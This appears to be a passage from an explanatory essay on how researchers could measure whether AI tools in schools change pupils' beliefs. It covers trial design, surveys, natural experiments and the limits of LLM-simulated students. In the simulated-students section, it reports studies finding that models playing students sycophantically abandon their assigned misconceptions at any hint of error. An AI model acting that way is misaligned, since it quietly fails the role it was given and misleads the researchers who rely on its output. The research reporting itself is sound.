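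Researchers should not plant errors in children's lessons for a term to see whether the children keep believing them. They can instead run a trial with materials that teachers would have used anyway, correct any dangerous mistake at once, and give every class a page of corrections after the last test. Parents may object more to questions about their children's politics than to the materials. Researchers can calculate the spread of opinion without names, but to measure whether beliefs persist, they need a code that links each pupil's tests. They should also avoid publishing results for single classes, because people might be able to identify a lone dissenter.

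Independent evaluation also matters, because the companies that supply the tools often have the best data on their use. The OpenAI report says that activated accounts, usage and satisfaction are not evidence of learning, and advises governments to arrange independent evaluations that a supplier can't refuse. This good advice also applies to OpenAI's own measurement suite.

### Watching without a trial

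Detecting the smallest plausible effects would take more classes than any trial will have, but whole countries are now adopting these tools. An archive of classroom materials would be an inexpensive first step. Each month, a random sample of teachers could submit everything they handed out in their most recent lesson and say where it came from. For model-written items, the archive would also keep the request, the date, the model's version and the unedited draft. It would need materials from before 2022 as well, so that researchers could tell whether variety has fallen. Teachers might tidy up what they submit or forget which sentences came from a model, so software that saved drafts automatically would give better records.

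Researchers could track learners' beliefs with international surveys such as IEA's *International Civic and Citizenship Education Study*, which measured pupils' civic knowledge, beliefs and attitudes in 2009, 2016 and 2022. The 2022 round came before chatbots had spread in schools, so it is a usable baseline. The next round will collect its main data in 2027, and IEA plans to publish the report in 2028 and the full database in 2029. Researchers could then compare the spread of answers as well as the averages, though much besides AI will have changed in those five years.

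Surveys also need to record who uses AI. PISA 2025 asked 15-year-olds how they use chatbots, and Hindustan Times' *What AI is doing to how children learn* (2026) reports that 760,000 students took part. Those who used chatbots for schoolwork scored about 20 points lower in science on average, but Andreas Schleicher, the education director of the OECD, which runs PISA, cautions that this doesn't show cause and effect. Weaker pupils may ask for more help. The same problem would arise in a survey that asked about both beliefs and AI use, unless something other than the pupils' own choices led some to use AI more than others.

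Staggered adoption can provide a comparison group, as it did for China's textbooks, but a fast rollout leaves little time to use it. The learning app in Estonia's AI Leap program, which runs on ChatGPT Edu, has reached nearly all of the country's 154 upper secondary schools, according to GovInsider's *Estonia exercises sovereignty in its ministry-led AI movement for schools*. About 900 students tested it in late 2025, Apolitical reports, and it opened to everyone in late January 2026. By March, 7,700 had activated accounts, and just under half of them used the app each week. The testers' head start of a few weeks was too short to change many beliefs, and hardly anyone is now left to compare the users with.

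The next stage, planned for September 2026, was to add vocational schools and new tenth-graders, according to the EU's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform. Vocational pupils differ from others in many ways, but researchers could still compare how each group's beliefs changed over time, provided someone surveyed both groups before the change. El Salvador's plan to extend its tutor to every public school would allow a larger study, which would work best if the government chose at random which schools went first.

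Model updates are another kind of natural experiment, because they happen on a known date and for reasons unrelated to any particular school. Qiu and colleagues used them this way with ChatGPT users. But an update reaches all of a model's users at once, so researchers have to compare them with users of a different model, or with a district that delays the switch.

### Simulated students

Instead of studying real pupils, researchers could have language models play them. A simulated class costs almost nothing, has no absences, and can take the same lesson under a hundred conditions, but it may not change its mind as a real class does.

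Do, Sonkar and Sachan (2026), in *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?*, tested this with seven models. Each played a student who had made a mistake, such as answering 63 to 82 − 25 by always subtracting the smaller digit from the larger. The model then received one of three kinds of feedback. Targeted feedback addressed the actual misconception, misaligned feedback addressed a different one, and generic feedback said only that the answer was wrong. The researchers calculated a selectivity score,

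targeted − ½ × (misaligned + generic),

where each term is the share of cases in which the model switched to the right answer.

The largest model switched in 96%, 94% and 93% of the arithmetic cases, for a score of about 0.02. No model scored above 0.14, even when told to consider whether the feedback was relevant. The models dropped the misconception at almost any hint of a mistake and solved the problem themselves. More capable models did this more, so greater capability alone won't correct it. Training on examples of selective behavior raised one small model's score by 0.56 on arithmetic problems, but another's by only 0.09 on real multiple-choice questions.

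The study didn't give the same feedback to real pupils. Some of them would surely also find the right answer after hearing only that theirs was wrong, so the ideal score is below 1 by an unknown amount. But a simulated pupil who can always retrieve the right answer is useless for research on what happens to people who can't.

Opinions simulated by language models can differ from people's both at the start and in how they change. *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (Proma, Druckman and colleagues, 2026) had 12 models imitate 341 people who had rated political statements from 0 to 4, seen other people's ratings and had a chance to revise their own. The models were given each person's demographic details and personality scores. Ten of the 12 produced initial ratings that differed significantly from the real ones. Making two random halves of the human sample match would require moving ratings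 by an average of 0.06 points, while making the models match the humans would require 0.28 to 1.40 points, depending on the model. Eleven of the models also followed other people's ratings more closely than the humans did, though the difference was not always significant. A simulated trial of homogenization would therefore start with the wrong spread of opinion and then probably shrink it too much.

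Other papers raise similar doubts about simulated students. *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (2026) warns that simulations can reduce the differences among learners to stereotypes, which would ruin any measure of how much their beliefs vary. *LLM-Based Educational Simulation* (2026) describes how a simulated student with strong ADHD symptoms may become more focused and compliant as a conversation goes on, without learning anything. A change like this would make it hard to test whether the student's beliefs last.

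*StudentSim* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes the best case for simulation. It trained models on the records of 60 learners of chess, English writing or mathematics, rather than describing a student to a model. In chess, the trained models chose the same move as the person they imitated 51% of the time, compared with 23% for GPT-5.4 when told to imitate that person. They also scored 0.91 for responsiveness to a tutor's guidance, compared with 0.72 for GPT-5.4.

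The responsiveness score measures how often the simulated student reaches the answer the tutor was steering toward, which was always correct. It doesn't test whether the real student would have reached that answer too. A high score means the simulated student is easy to teach, which is useful for training a tutor but is little evidence of who would resist a false or slanted explanation. Chess moves and multiple-choice answers also differ greatly from opinions about a strike.

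*Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (2026) concludes that only a comparison with real learners can show what a simulation still gets wrong. For beliefs, that comparison would require most of the trial that has yet to be run. Until then, simulated pupils are best used to prepare for the trial, for example to find confusing test questions or check that the software records every draft.
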